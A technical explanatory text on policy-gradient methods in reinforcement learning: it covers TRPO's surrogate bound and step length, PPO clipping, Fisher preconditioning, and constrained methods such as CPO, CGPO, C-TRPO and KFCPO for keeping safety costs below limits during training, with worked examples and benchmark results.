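Each term is the change in how often the agent visits a state, multiplied by the new policy's average advantage there. Both factors are zero at the old policy and, for small steps, grow in proportion to the step size, so their product grows with the square of the step size.

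In the task that needs two right decisions in a row, J = p². Starting from p = 0.5, the surrogate is 0.25 + (p − 0.5), which is too low by (p − 0.5)². The surrogate can also be too high. Suppose a robot enters a room with probability p, earns 0.2 for entering, and earns another 1 for doing a job there correctly. The same parameter controls both decisions, and the robot does the job correctly with probability 1 − p. Then J = p(1.2 − p), and the surrogate, again starting from p = 0.5, is too high by (p − 0.5)².

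| New p | Two decisions: surrogate | Two decisions: return | Room: surrogate | Room: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A learner that maximised the surrogate for the room would raise p as far as it could, even though the return is highest at p = 0.6.

### Bounding the missing curvature

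A limit on the change in behaviour bounds this error. Suppose the two policies share random numbers, coupled so that in every state they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The smallest possible α is the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state, where the distance is half the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| over the actions. Paired runs of the two policies are identical until their first disagreement. The surrogate accounts for that disagreement correctly, because the agent is still in a state that the old policy reaches. It omits only the effect of further disagreements in the same run, and the probability of two or more is of order α². In both tasks in the table, α is |p − 0.5| and the error has size exactly α².

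Schulman and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. Let ε be the largest absolute advantage of the old policy. The new policy's average advantage in any state is then at most 2αε in size. At step t, the averages over the states of the two policies differ by at most 4αε times 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which bounds the probability that the runs have already separated. Adding these differences over all steps, with discounting, gives at most 4εγα²/(1−γ)². Since α² is never larger than the largest KL divergence in any state,

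J(π′) ≥ J̃(π′) − C · KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound for mixtures, in which the new policy acts like the old one with probability 1 − α and like another policy the rest of the time. The newer result covers any two stochastic policies, including neural networks with different weights. C contains a factor of γ, and so do the cross terms when Furmston and Lever write them using the gradients of the next states' values. Both are zero when γ = 0, because later states then have no effect on the return.

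The right-hand side of the bound equals J(π) when the policy doesn't change. A learner that knows the advantages exactly and maximises this expression at each update therefore never lowers its return. But its updates are very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. To second order, even the steepest gradient possible with these values gives an update with a KL divergence of about 0.000003.

Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, which is more than 3,000 times as large. They also limited the average divergence over visited states instead of the maximum, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. On cart-pole balancing, the only task where they could limit the maximum, doing so led to somewhat slower learning.

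With these substitutions, the guarantee no longer holds. When ε = 1 and KL_max = 0.01, the bound allows the return to be 396 below the surrogate. But the performance difference lemma already limits any change in return to 1/(1−γ) = 100, so a margin of 396 doesn't rule out any possible drop in return.

### The TRPO update

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) approximates the surrogate by its slope and the KL divergence by ½ΔᵀFΔ. The best direction is then the natural gradient F⁻¹g, and setting the KL divergence equal to δ fixes the length:

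Δ = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g

Each update has four stages:

1. The agent runs the current policy, and the learner estimates g and the action values from the runs.
2. The learner solves Fx = g approximately by the method of conjugate gradients, which needs only products of F with vectors. Ten iterations were enough in the original experiments, and more did not speed up learning.
3. It multiplies x by √(2δ/(xᵀFx)).
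4. It tests the full step on the sampled data and keeps shortening it until the surrogate improves and the KL divergence is within the limit.

Multiplying a vector by F takes about as much computation as a gradient, so ten of these products would account for more than 90% of the work. Schulman and colleagues reduced this computation by estimating F from a tenth of the data. The fourth stage, the line search, matters because the first three rely on approximations. They report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

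TRPO inverts F, not H, so it is a first-order method, as Liu and colleagues note. The terminology is confusing because programmers compute Fx as a "Hessian-vector product", where the Hessian is that of the KL divergence, not the return. The line search accounts for some of the return's curvature, since the surrogate contains A₁ + A₂, but not for the cross terms.

The formula for Δ also makes the step independent of the scale of the reward. In the one-decision task at p = 0.5, the natural gradient is R and gᵀF⁻¹g is 0.25R², so with δ = 0.01 the step is 0.28 for every positive R. For the same reason, the step does not shrink when the gradient shrinks near an optimum. In the room task, the first TRPO update moves p from 0.5 to 0.570 and raises the return from 0.350 to 0.359. The second moves p to 0.638, past the best value of 0.6, and the return falls slightly. The line search accepts both steps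 because the surrogate rises each time and the true KL divergence stays just below 0.01.

The experiments nevertheless support this way of setting the step length. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, using networks with between 364 and 8,206 parameters. With TRPO, the robots learned all three gaits. With the natural gradient and the best fixed step size the researchers tried, they learned to swim but never hopped or walked forward. Both methods follow the natural gradient, so the difference lies in how they set the step length. The comparison used five runs per method and measured learning, not the number of harmful updates.

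### Trust regions that use H

In numerical optimisation, a trust-region method usually includes curvature in its model of the objective. It maximises

gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ r

where the radius r limits how far the method relies on the quadratic model. Many versions compare the actual gain with the predicted gain after each step, then enlarge r if the prediction was good and shrink it if not. Positive curvature causes no reversal here. In the two-decision task at p = 0.5, where the Newton step is −2, this method moves by +r.

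Liu and colleagues restrict an algorithm of this type to a plane, and their practical version adjusts the radius during training. Their theory gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed to bring the gradient below a target length. Reducing the target tenfold multiplies the bound by 10,000 for REINFORCE, by about 3,200 for their basic method and by 1,000 for a version that also reduces noise. Some methods without second derivatives match the last figure, so curvature does not give these algorithms an advantage in the number of samples. It does guarantee that the algorithm does not stop where the return still curves upward within the plane.

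However, a limit on ‖Δ‖ restricts the distance between parameters, which is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. An algorithm can avoid this problem by using H in the model of the return and F in the limit on the change in behaviour.

In the room task, the first update of such a method is the same as TRPO's, because the KL limit stops it. The second update starts at p = 0.570, where the maximum of the model with H is only 0.12 away in θ. This is well within the limit, so the update stops at p = 0.599, where the return is almost exactly its maximum of 0.36.

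Liu and colleagues mention a related 2020 proposal that replaces TRPO's linear objective with a quadratic one and solves it by quasi-Newton methods, but with no theoretical guarantee. Expanding the surrogate to second order would not be enough for the room task, because A₁ + A₂ is zero there at p = 0.5 and all the downward curvature comes from the cross terms. The cross terms are also the hardest to estimate, which helps explain why TRPO's less computationally demanding approximation became more common.

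### A KL limit near the cliff

In the cliff example, actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so F = 100 and the KL divergence of a move Δ is 50Δ². A KL limit of 0.01 allows a move of at most 0.014. Starting from θ = 0.7, this move increases θ to 0.714 and J from 0.685 to 0.691.

The limit also helps at θ = 0.5, where the second derivative gave no indication of the edge. It again allows a move of only 0.014, and the policy approaches the best θ of 0.725 in about 16 updates. The KL limit works well in this example because the chance of going over the edge depends on how many standard deviations away it is, and no update can reduce that number by more than 0.14.

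If actions beyond the edge earn −1,000 instead of −10, the policy's action probabilities don't change, so F is still 100 and the limit still allows a move of 0.014. The return at θ = 0.7 is now −0.65 and its slope is about −43, so an exact gradient would move the learner away from the edge. But 87% of batches of 100 runs contain no action beyond the edge. In those batches, the rewards are the same as before and the estimated slope is usually positive. When it is, the learner moves to 0.714 and J falls to −1.42.

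| Reward beyond the edge | Move allowed | J at θ = 0.7 | J at θ = 0.714 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.014 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
| −1,000 | 0.014 | −0.65 | −1.42 |

A limit of 0.0001 would shorten the move to 0.0014, but its direction would still be wrong.

The theoretical penalty C would not have helped either. The bound covers the change in visited states and assumes that the learner knows the advantages. This task has a single decision, so the surrogate is exact and C is zero. In a longer task with the same kind of cliff, C would grow roughly in proportion to the reward beyond the edge, because ε is the largest absolute advantage. The fixed δ that replaced the penalty does not change with that reward, so an engineer has to account for the reward when choosing δ.

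An average KL limit has two further gaps. It weights each state by how often the old policy visits it, so an average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 in states that account for 1% of visits. Within a state, it weights each action by its old probability, so raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of only about 0.001. An update could therefore make an action that breaks a machine a thousand times as likely while using only a tenth of a limit of 0.01.

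### Clipping in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and other researchers introduced in 2017, tries to get a similar effect from ordinary gradient steps, without conjugate gradients or products with F. For each sampled action, let u be the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO replaces the action's contribution to the surrogate, uA, with

min( uA, clip(u, 1−c, 1+c)·A )

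where clip holds u between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is often 0.2. If A = 2, the contribution rises from 2 to 2.4 as u goes from 1 to 1.2 and then stays at 2.4. The gradient for that action is zero beyond this point, so the learner has no incentive to make the action still more likely. If A is negative, the gradient vanishes once u falls below 0.8. When u has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the gradient, so the learner can correct the mistake.

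Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the intended range, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. The learner usually takes many gradient steps on each batch, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* that clipping has no effect on the first one, because every ratio is then 1. The length of that step depends on the slope and the optimiser's settings, so it can already take ratios outside the range. Later steps that respond to other actions can push a clipped ratio further out, because the policy uses the same weights for all actions. Ilyas and colleagues also prove that the clipped objective can have infinitely many optima, with only one of them inside the range.

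Their measurements on a simulated humanoid matched this analysis. The largest ratios in PPO's updates repeatedly exceeded 1 + c. Standard PPO code kept the average KL divergence small, but a version without its extra adjustments did not. TRPO kept the average within its limit, as designed, but its largest KL divergence in any state was several orders of magnitude higher.

A follow-up paper, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), revised part of the earlier findings. With tuned settings, TRPO and both versions of PPO kept the average KL divergence small, but all three still broke the ratio limit. The later result is the better guide to the average KL divergence, and it suggests that PPO's control of behaviour depends heavily on tuning.

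Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO with every combination of four adjustments, including reward scaling and a learning rate that falls during training. Across their benchmark tasks, such adjustments affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Much of PPO's reported advantage over TRPO therefore came from code unrelated to clipping.

The KL divergence can be large even when every sampled ratio is within the clipping range. If every action's ratio were at least 0.8, the divergence could not exceed −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, but a batch often contains only one action from each state. Suppose the old probabilities of three actions are (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) and the new ones are (0.12, 0.001, 0.879). If the agent sampled only the first action, its ratio of 1.2 is within the range, while the KL divergence is about 2.4. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) identifies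 this problem and proposes clipping when the KL divergence in the state reaches a limit. This variant tests the divergence itself, but like ordinary clipping, it removes the incentive to move further without reversing a step that has gone too far.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether the trust region explains the success of these methods. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), standard PPO, which goes through each batch ten times, consistently violated the ratio limit. PPO with a single pass and the plain policy gradient both stayed within the limit but performed worse. Staying within the limit is therefore not enough for good performance. The experiment does not show that violating it helps, because ten passes also give the learner more gradient steps per batch. Final performance also does not measure how often the return fell during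 training.

### Preconditioning with the Fisher matrix

F can also change the direction of an update without any limit on the KL divergence. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way to train larger networks. The optimiser multiplies the gradient of the training loss by the inverse of an approximate Fisher matrix for that loss. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the exact matrix would have about 69 billion entries, so such optimisers approximate it by a Kronecker product, which builds a matrix of that size from two 512 × 512 matrices.

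Castanyer and colleagues combined the optimiser with extra connections that carry the features of the input image directly to every later layer. The modified PPO beat the standard version in 83.64% of the Atari games, with a median improvement of 31.40%. For PQN, an algorithm that learns action values instead of a separate policy, the modified version was better in 90% of 57 games, with a median improvement of 83.27%. On two simulated control tasks, standard PPO's performance collapsed as the network grew, while the modified version remained stable at every size tested.

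These results show that rescaling by a Fisher matrix can make training more reliable, but they are not evidence about H. The matrix describes the training loss, and the method does not cap the change in behaviour at a chosen δ. The headline figures for PPO and PQN also combine the effects of the optimiser and the new connections. In separate tests with PQN, the optimiser alone prevented deeper networks from collapsing.

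Low curvature in a loss can be a symptom of failed training, so it does not guarantee that training is safe. Castanyer and colleagues tracked the trace of the Hessian of PQN's loss, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace was high in the shallow networks, which learned well, and close to zero in the deep ones, which failed. The gradients in the deep networks had nearly vanished too, so the surface was flat because the networks had almost stopped responding to the data. The trace here measures the curvature of the loss, not the curvature of the return.

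The Kronecker-factored optimiser needs more computation than standard ones, although Castanyer and colleagues reduced the difference by simulating many environments at once. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) tests a substitute that needs less computation. In experiments with PQN on ten Atari games, the Kronecker-factored optimiser made the network's internal features closer to a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, although the loss did not reward this. Adding a loss term that rewards such features closed much of the performance gap between an ordinary first-order optimiser and the Kronecker-factored one. Part of the benefit of Fisher preconditioning may therefore come from better-conditioned features, which a learner can obtain without estimating curvature.

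## Keeping safety constraints during training

A KL limit does not distinguish an update that causes accidents from one that prevents them. To keep harm below a chosen level, the learner needs a separate measure of harm and has to check it at every update.

### The cost return and its curvature

In a constrained Markov decision process, the safety cost is a function C(s,a), such as 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and its limit is d. The cost return is the expected discounted total,

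J_C(θ) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

where C_t is the cost at step t. The aim is to find the policy with the highest J(θ) among those with J_C(θ) ≤ d. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

J_C has the same form as J, with costs in place of rewards, so the policy gradient and policy Hessian theorems apply to it unchanged. It has its own gradient b, Hessian H_C and advantages. The harmful curvature has the opposite sign, because upward curvature makes the cost exceed the linear prediction.

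Most methods replace the true constraint with a linear one:

J_C(θ) + bᵀΔ ≤ d

If a step meets this limit exactly, the true cost return is about d + ½ΔᵀH_CΔ. So if the cost curves upward along the step, the step violates the constraint, whatever the shape of the return.

Suppose an agent draws a number a from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1, and its reward is a. If a exceeds 1, a machine breaks, at a cost of 1. Then J = θ, so H is zero everywhere, and J_C is the probability of a breakage. The limit on J_C is 1%. At θ = 0.7, the probability is 0.135% and its slope is 0.044, so under the linear constraint, θ can rise by 0.195. After that step, the return has risen by exactly the predicted amount, but the breakage probability has risen to 14.7%. The second derivative of J_C at θ = 0.7 is 1.33. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted probability to only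 3.5%, because the curvature increases to about 24 as θ rises.

Adding a KL limit of 0.01 removes nearly all of this error. Each update can then move θ by at most 0.014. Four full steps take θ to 0.757, and the fifth stops at the linear constraint, where the true probability is 1.04%, still slightly over the safety limit. J_C curves upward here, so its tangent lies below it, and any step that exactly meets the linear constraint violates the true constraint.

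### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) combines a cost constraint with the trust region of TRPO. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a surrogate for the cost return in the same way as the surrogate for return, from the old policy's states and cost advantages. Each update should maximise the surrogate return while keeping the surrogate cost within d and the average KL divergence within δ. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO approximates it by

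maximise gᵀΔ, subject to J_C(θ) − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ δ

An update has five stages:

1. The agent runs the current policy, and the learner estimates J_C, g, b and products with F.
2. The learner checks whether any step within the KL limit satisfies the linear cost constraint. No such step exists if J_C exceeds d by more than √(2δ·bᵀF⁻¹b), the largest predicted reduction in cost that the KL limit allows.
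3. If a suitable step exists, the learner computes Δ = (1/λ)F⁻¹(g − νb).
4. Otherwise, it takes a recovery step, Δ = −√(2δ/(bᵀF⁻¹b))·F⁻¹b, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the return.
5. A line search shortens the step until the sampled surrogates and the KL divergence meet their limits.

λ and ν come from the dual problem, which has one unknown for the KL limit and one for each cost constraint, however many parameters the policy has. With a single cost constraint, the dual has an explicit solution. The multiplier ν is the amount of return that offsets one unit of cost. When the cost constraint doesn't restrict the step, ν is zero and the update is the same as TRPO's.

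For example, let F be the identity matrix, δ = 0.02, g = (1, 1) and b = (0, 1), and let the cost return be 0.1 below its limit. The KL limit allows steps of length up to 0.2. TRPO would move by (0.141, 0.141), which would raise the predicted cost return by 0.141 and break the cost limit. CPO moves by (0.173, 0.1), with ν = 0.42, and its predicted gain in return is 0.273 instead of TRPO's 0.283. If the cost return were 0.3 above its limit, no allowed step could bring it back to the limit, and CPO would take the recovery step (0, −0.2).

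CPO moves mostly along the first parameter because changing it has no first-order effect on the cost. If the cost's second derivative along that parameter is 2, the step adds 0.03 to the cost return and breaks the limit.

The line search catches some of these errors. The surrogate for cost contains the cost's own version of A₁ + A₂ and is exact in a task with one decision, so in the machine example the line search would shorten the fifth step until the breakage probability was within 1%. But the surrogate omits the cross terms. Suppose an accident requires ten risky choices in a row, a single safe choice ends the run, and the agent makes each risky choice with probability 0.5. The accident rate is then about 0.1%. If the limit is 0.2%, the surrogate stays within it until the probability of a risky choice reaches 0.552. The KL divergence of that step is only 0.006 per decision, so the line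 search accepts it, but the true accident rate is 0.26%, about a third above the limit.

### The worst-case violation and the experiments

The bound that Schulman and colleagues proved for the surrogate depends on the largest KL divergence in any state, which TRPO does not control. Achiam and colleagues prove one that depends on the average, which both TRPO and CPO limit. For the CPO update before linearisation, it gives

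J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage over the old policy. The same expression, with reward advantages in place of cost advantages, limits how far the return can fall.

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost return to exceed its limit by 1,400 times ε_C. If no step costs more than 1, the cost return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_C is below about 0.07. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, ε_C would have to be below 0.0007. For short steps, ε_C shrinks in proportion to the step length, so the excess shrinks with its square, as expected of an error due to curvature. The bound is large because it contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which grows rapidly with the length of the task. *ACPO* (2023) addresses tasks that limit the average cost per step without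 discounting, for which this bound becomes trivial. It replaces the bound with one that depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor from 1,400 to about 5,600. In the Circle tasks, a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever they left a narrow strip. In the Gather tasks, the point mass and the ant collected apples and avoided bombs. The limits on the cost return ranged from 0.1 to 10. CPO brought the cost return close to its limit in all five tasks, and the point mass's cost return followed the limit almost exactly. The violations were therefore tiny compared with what the theorem permits, and the theorem does not explain why.

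In most of these tasks, the learner constrained a stricter cost, which added to the true cost the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This provided a safety margin and made the cost less abrupt. With the true cost alone, CPO still nearly satisfied the constraint.

The comparisons help separate the effect of the KL limit from that of the cost constraint. TRPO, with the same KL limit but no cost constraint, learned policies that broke the cost limit. A primal-dual method with the same trust region adjusted the Lagrange multiplier ν gradually, adding a multiple of the current violation after each update. It usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training but not throughout. On the ant's Circle task, the cost rose sharply when the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, because ν could not rise fast enough. Starting ν at 1,000 kept the point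 mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that policies can violate their constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

Choosing a fixed penalty coefficient in advance was also difficult. With a coefficient of 1, the ant accumulated very high constraint costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. CPO avoids this choice by recomputing the coefficient at every update.

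CPO has done less well in later tests. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, cite benchmark studies in which it often failed to enforce constraints in tasks with many inputs or incomplete observations. They also tested CPO on PointGoal, a task from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark in which a simple robot must reach a target without entering hazardous areas. CPO finished with an average cost of 28.05, above the benchmark's usual limit of 25. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, trained it on the same task for ten times as long and obtained 28.2.

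### Predicting the cost of a finite run

Part of the problem is that CPO predicts a different cost from the one benchmarks measure. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that most benchmarks add up costs over a run of fixed length, without discounting. CPO's surrogate assumes an endless run with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Even in a simple task, the surrogate was sometimes off by more than the change in cost it was meant to predict.

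Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO) needs a simulator whose physics is differentiable. Software can then trace how a small parameter change alters each action, each later state and the total cost of the run. This gives b for the undiscounted cost over the actual length of the run. CGPO uses b to predict the cost linearly and chooses the step much as CPO does, but limits the distance between parameter vectors instead of the KL divergence.

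Its worst-case bound contains the cost's Hessian explicitly. If the squared length of the step is at most r², then

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + ½L_C·r²

where L_C is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H_C along the step. In the machine example, the second derivative of the breakage probability never exceeds 6.4 during the fifth step. The bound is therefore 1.05%, and the actual probability is 1.04%. A bound based on curvature can be far tighter than one based on the worst state and the discount factor, but it requires a value for L_C.

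Dai and colleagues acknowledge that L_C is hard to obtain, so CGPO adapts r instead. After each update, it divides the distance between the new cost return and the limit by the error of the linear prediction. A low ratio means the error was large relative to that distance, so CGPO shortens the next step. It also compares the predicted and actual changes in return. The method therefore adjusts to curvature only after taking a step, and that step may already have broken the constraint.

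Dai and colleagues tested CGPO on four simulated tasks. Balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with an arm had limits on position, while running with each of two robots had limits on speed. The table shows the percentage of updates near the limit that violated it. SHAC-Lag uses the same kind of simulator gradient as CGPO but handles the constraint with a penalty whose weight is gradually adjusted.

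| Task | CGPO | CPO | Primal-dual method | SHAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 46.3% |
| Reacher | 14.3% | 30.7% | 64.4% | 50.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.3% | no result | 74.6% | 65.9% |
| Ant | 6.4% | 24.6% | 51.8% | 57.5% |

CPO has no result for HalfCheetah because it did not find the best policy within the limit. CGPO found such a policy in the fewest simulated steps on all four tasks, for example 1.15 million on Reacher compared with 1.98 million for CPO. The results for SHAC-Lag suggest that accurate gradients are not enough if the Lagrange multiplier on the cost adjusts too slowly as the policy changes.

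Even so, CGPO broke the limit in about one in seven of these updates on Reacher. Its predictions were less accurate on HalfCheetah, where the simulated physics is less smooth. For systems that cannot be differentiated, the learner can train a neural network to imitate the environment and differentiate the network instead. This worked on two test tasks, but it takes more computation, and the network's errors carry over into b.

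### Slowing down near the limit

In CPO, the cost constraint has no effect until the linear limit is within reach of a single update. The policy can therefore approach the limit at full speed and overshoot it. Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose, instead shortens cost-increasing steps as the limit approaches. It adds a cost term to the KL divergence:

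D = KL + β·[ φ(m − x) − φ(m) + φ′(m)·x ]

Here m = d − J_C(θ) is the remaining margin, x is the surrogate's predicted rise in cost, and φ(m) = m·ln m in the experiments. D is infinite if x exceeds m. The update maximises the surrogate return subject to D ≤ δ, so one limit replaces CPO's separate limits on cost and KL divergence.

For small steps, this replaces the Fisher matrix F with

F + (β/m)·bbᵀ

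The extra term restricts movement along b more tightly as the margin m shrinks. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the predicted cost can change by at most √(2δm) in one update, which is 0.45 when the margin is 10 and 0.14 when it is 1. When the margin is below 0.02, this quadratic limit is larger than the margin, so keeping the step safe depends on the line search. The matrix bbᵀ comes from the slope of the cost rather than from H_C, so C-TRPO allows for the cost's curvature without measuring it.

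The formula also depends on the units of cost. In the machine example at θ = 0.757, C-TRPO's quadratic limit allows a step of 0.013. If each breakage costs 1,000 instead of 1 and the cost limit rises from 0.01 to 10, the constraint is the same, but the allowed step shrinks to 0.0011. Using −ln m for φ would remove this dependence. Milosevic and colleagues considered both functions and chose m·ln m because it performed better in their experiments.

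A C-TRPO update from a safe policy would always produce another safe policy if the learner could compute the divergence exactly. In practice it can't, because the exact divergence depends on the new policy's cost return, which the learner doesn't know before trying that policy. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that training never leaves the safe set in the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients. For actual updates, they prove a bound like CPO's, with a somewhat smaller value in place of δ.

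When sampling or approximation errors lead to an unsafe policy, C-TRPO takes recovery steps until the cost return falls to 80% of the limit. This margin keeps the policy from hovering at the boundary. In an experiment, C-TRPO without the margin still had smaller total violations than CPO with it, which shows that the new divergence also reduces violations on its own.

The table compares the two methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks after 10 million training steps. "Cost regret" is the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit during training. Each figure is an average over five runs, excluding the most extreme results.

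| Task | Return, C-TRPO | Return, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3,099 | 3,107 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 244 | 1,324 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2,834 | 2,824 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 105 | 1,142 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5,513 | 5,570 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 186 | 117 |
| HopperVelocity | 1,669 | 1,696 | 20.4 | 25.7 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
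| CarButton | 1.0 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 6,300 | 6,067 |
| PointGoal | 20.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 | 29.8 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| PointPush | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 2,626 | 2,701 |

C-TRPO had similar returns and less regret on six of the eight tasks. The large reductions in regret were mostly on tasks that penalise speed. On CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush, where a robot moves among obstacles, regret hardly changed and the final cost was still above 25. The penalty method P3O, one of the nine existing algorithms in the comparison, had lower regret than C-TRPO on six tasks, including AntVelocity, where its return was also slightly higher. But on RacecarCircle its return was 0.9, compared with C-TRPO's 30.3.

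Lim and Yoo's algorithm, KFCPO, also becomes more cautious near the limit. It computes separate natural gradients for return and cost and blends them. The weight on the cost gradient rises from near zero to near one as the recent average cost passes a chosen fraction of the limit. To invert the Fisher matrices, KFCPO uses the Kronecker approximation described in the previous section instead of conjugate gradients. It also undoes any minibatch update that causes a KL divergence above 0.005. The "curvature" in the Kronecker method's name refers to F, so KFCPO does not use H_C either. Lim and Yoo do not give a bound on violations.

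The experiments compared KFCPO with six other algorithms on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs of a million steps each. On PointGoal, KFCPO's average cost was 21.46, and its return was 50.2% higher than that of TRPO with an adjustable cost penalty. CPO had a higher return but, as before, exceeded the cost limit. On CarGoal, KFCPO's return was 10.3% higher than that of the best alternative within the limit, and its average cost was 16.07, compared with 22.29 for that alternative. On the two tasks where the robot must press the correct one of several buttons, only KFCPO satisfied the constraint, though every algorithm received little reward.

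Lim and Yoo attribute CPO's violations partly to errors in the conjugate gradient method. Their experiments don't establish this, because KFCPO also differs from CPO in its blending rule and its strict KL limit. When a step that lowers the cost would also lower the return, the blending rule removes the conflicting part of the cost gradient, which is the whole gradient if the two are exactly opposed. This would happen in the machine example, where θ is the only parameter, so KFCPO could not bring the breakage probability back down. Exact opposition is unlikely in a large network, and Lim and Yoo argue that the weights keep any remaining push towards higher cost small when the policy is near the cost limit.

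### Sampling error

The bounds for CPO, C-TRPO and CGPO all assume that the learner knows the cost return and its gradient or advantages exactly. In practice, sampling error can be much larger than the error from curvature. If the breakage probability is 1%, an estimate from a batch of 100 runs has a standard error of one percentage point, while curvature caused an error of only 0.04 points in the machine example. Reducing the sampling error to that size would take about 60,000 runs per update. About 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no breakage, so the estimates of J_C and b are both zero and CPO updates the policy as if there were no constraint.

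CPO's worst-case bound rises by however much the learner underestimates the new policy's surrogate cost, so the bound is still usable if we know how large that error could be. C-TRPO's guarantee of safe trust regions is more fragile because it depends on the margin m, and an error in J_C can make an unsafe policy appear to have a positive margin. Milosevic and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors on AntVelocity by adding random noise to the learner's estimates of future cost. Cost regret increased with the noise, but final return fell only slightly at the noise level where they report a drop, so monitoring return alone would not have revealed the problem.

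Biased estimates can also cause violations. Achiam and colleagues found that, for the ant and the humanoid, an estimator that gave too much weight to distant costs greatly overestimated the size of b, which led CPO to take unsafe steps. They corrected this by giving distant costs less weight when estimating the cost advantages.

A guarantee that accounts for sampling error would need a confidence margin between the estimated cost and the limit. With 10,000 runs of the machine task, for example, an observed breakage rate below 0.8% would give about 97.5% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. Safe Policy Gradient applies the same approach to return, and in both cases it requires many more runs.

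### Limits of expected-cost constraints

Even with perfect estimates, a trust region with a cost constraint keeps training safe only if the starting policy is safe, among other conditions. If the machine example starts at θ = 0.9, the breakage probability is 15.9%, and a KL limit of 0.01 lets each recovery step reduce θ by only 0.014. Bringing the probability down to about 1% takes ten updates. With 100 runs per update, about 65 of those 1,000 runs break the machine, compared with 10 for a policy at the 1% cost limit. The KL limit prolongs the unsafe period here, as small gradient steps do.

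The cost must also include the harm that matters. In the Goal tasks that Lim and Yoo used, the robot's surroundings contain hazards and vases, but only the hazards carry a cost. A robot could knock over every vase without incurring any cost. For real systems, engineers have to anticipate each kind of damage and find a signal that measures it.

The KL limit does not fill this gap, because it restricts each update and not the total change. In the machine example, n updates in the same direction, each with a KL divergence of 0.01, produce a divergence of 0.01n² from the starting policy. After 100 updates, that divergence is 100 and θ has moved by 14 standard deviations. CPO checks J_C again at every update, so the constrained cost cannot drift in this way if its estimates are accurate, but harm that the cost function does not measure still can. The ant that learned to run after about 350 small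 updates shows how cautious steps can lead to a new skill, with risks that the early policies did not have.

A limit on expected cost also permits rare disasters. Suppose one policy causes a cost of 1 in every run, and another causes a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so CPO would treat them as equally safe. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the average makes it harder to impose limits on individual runs or states.

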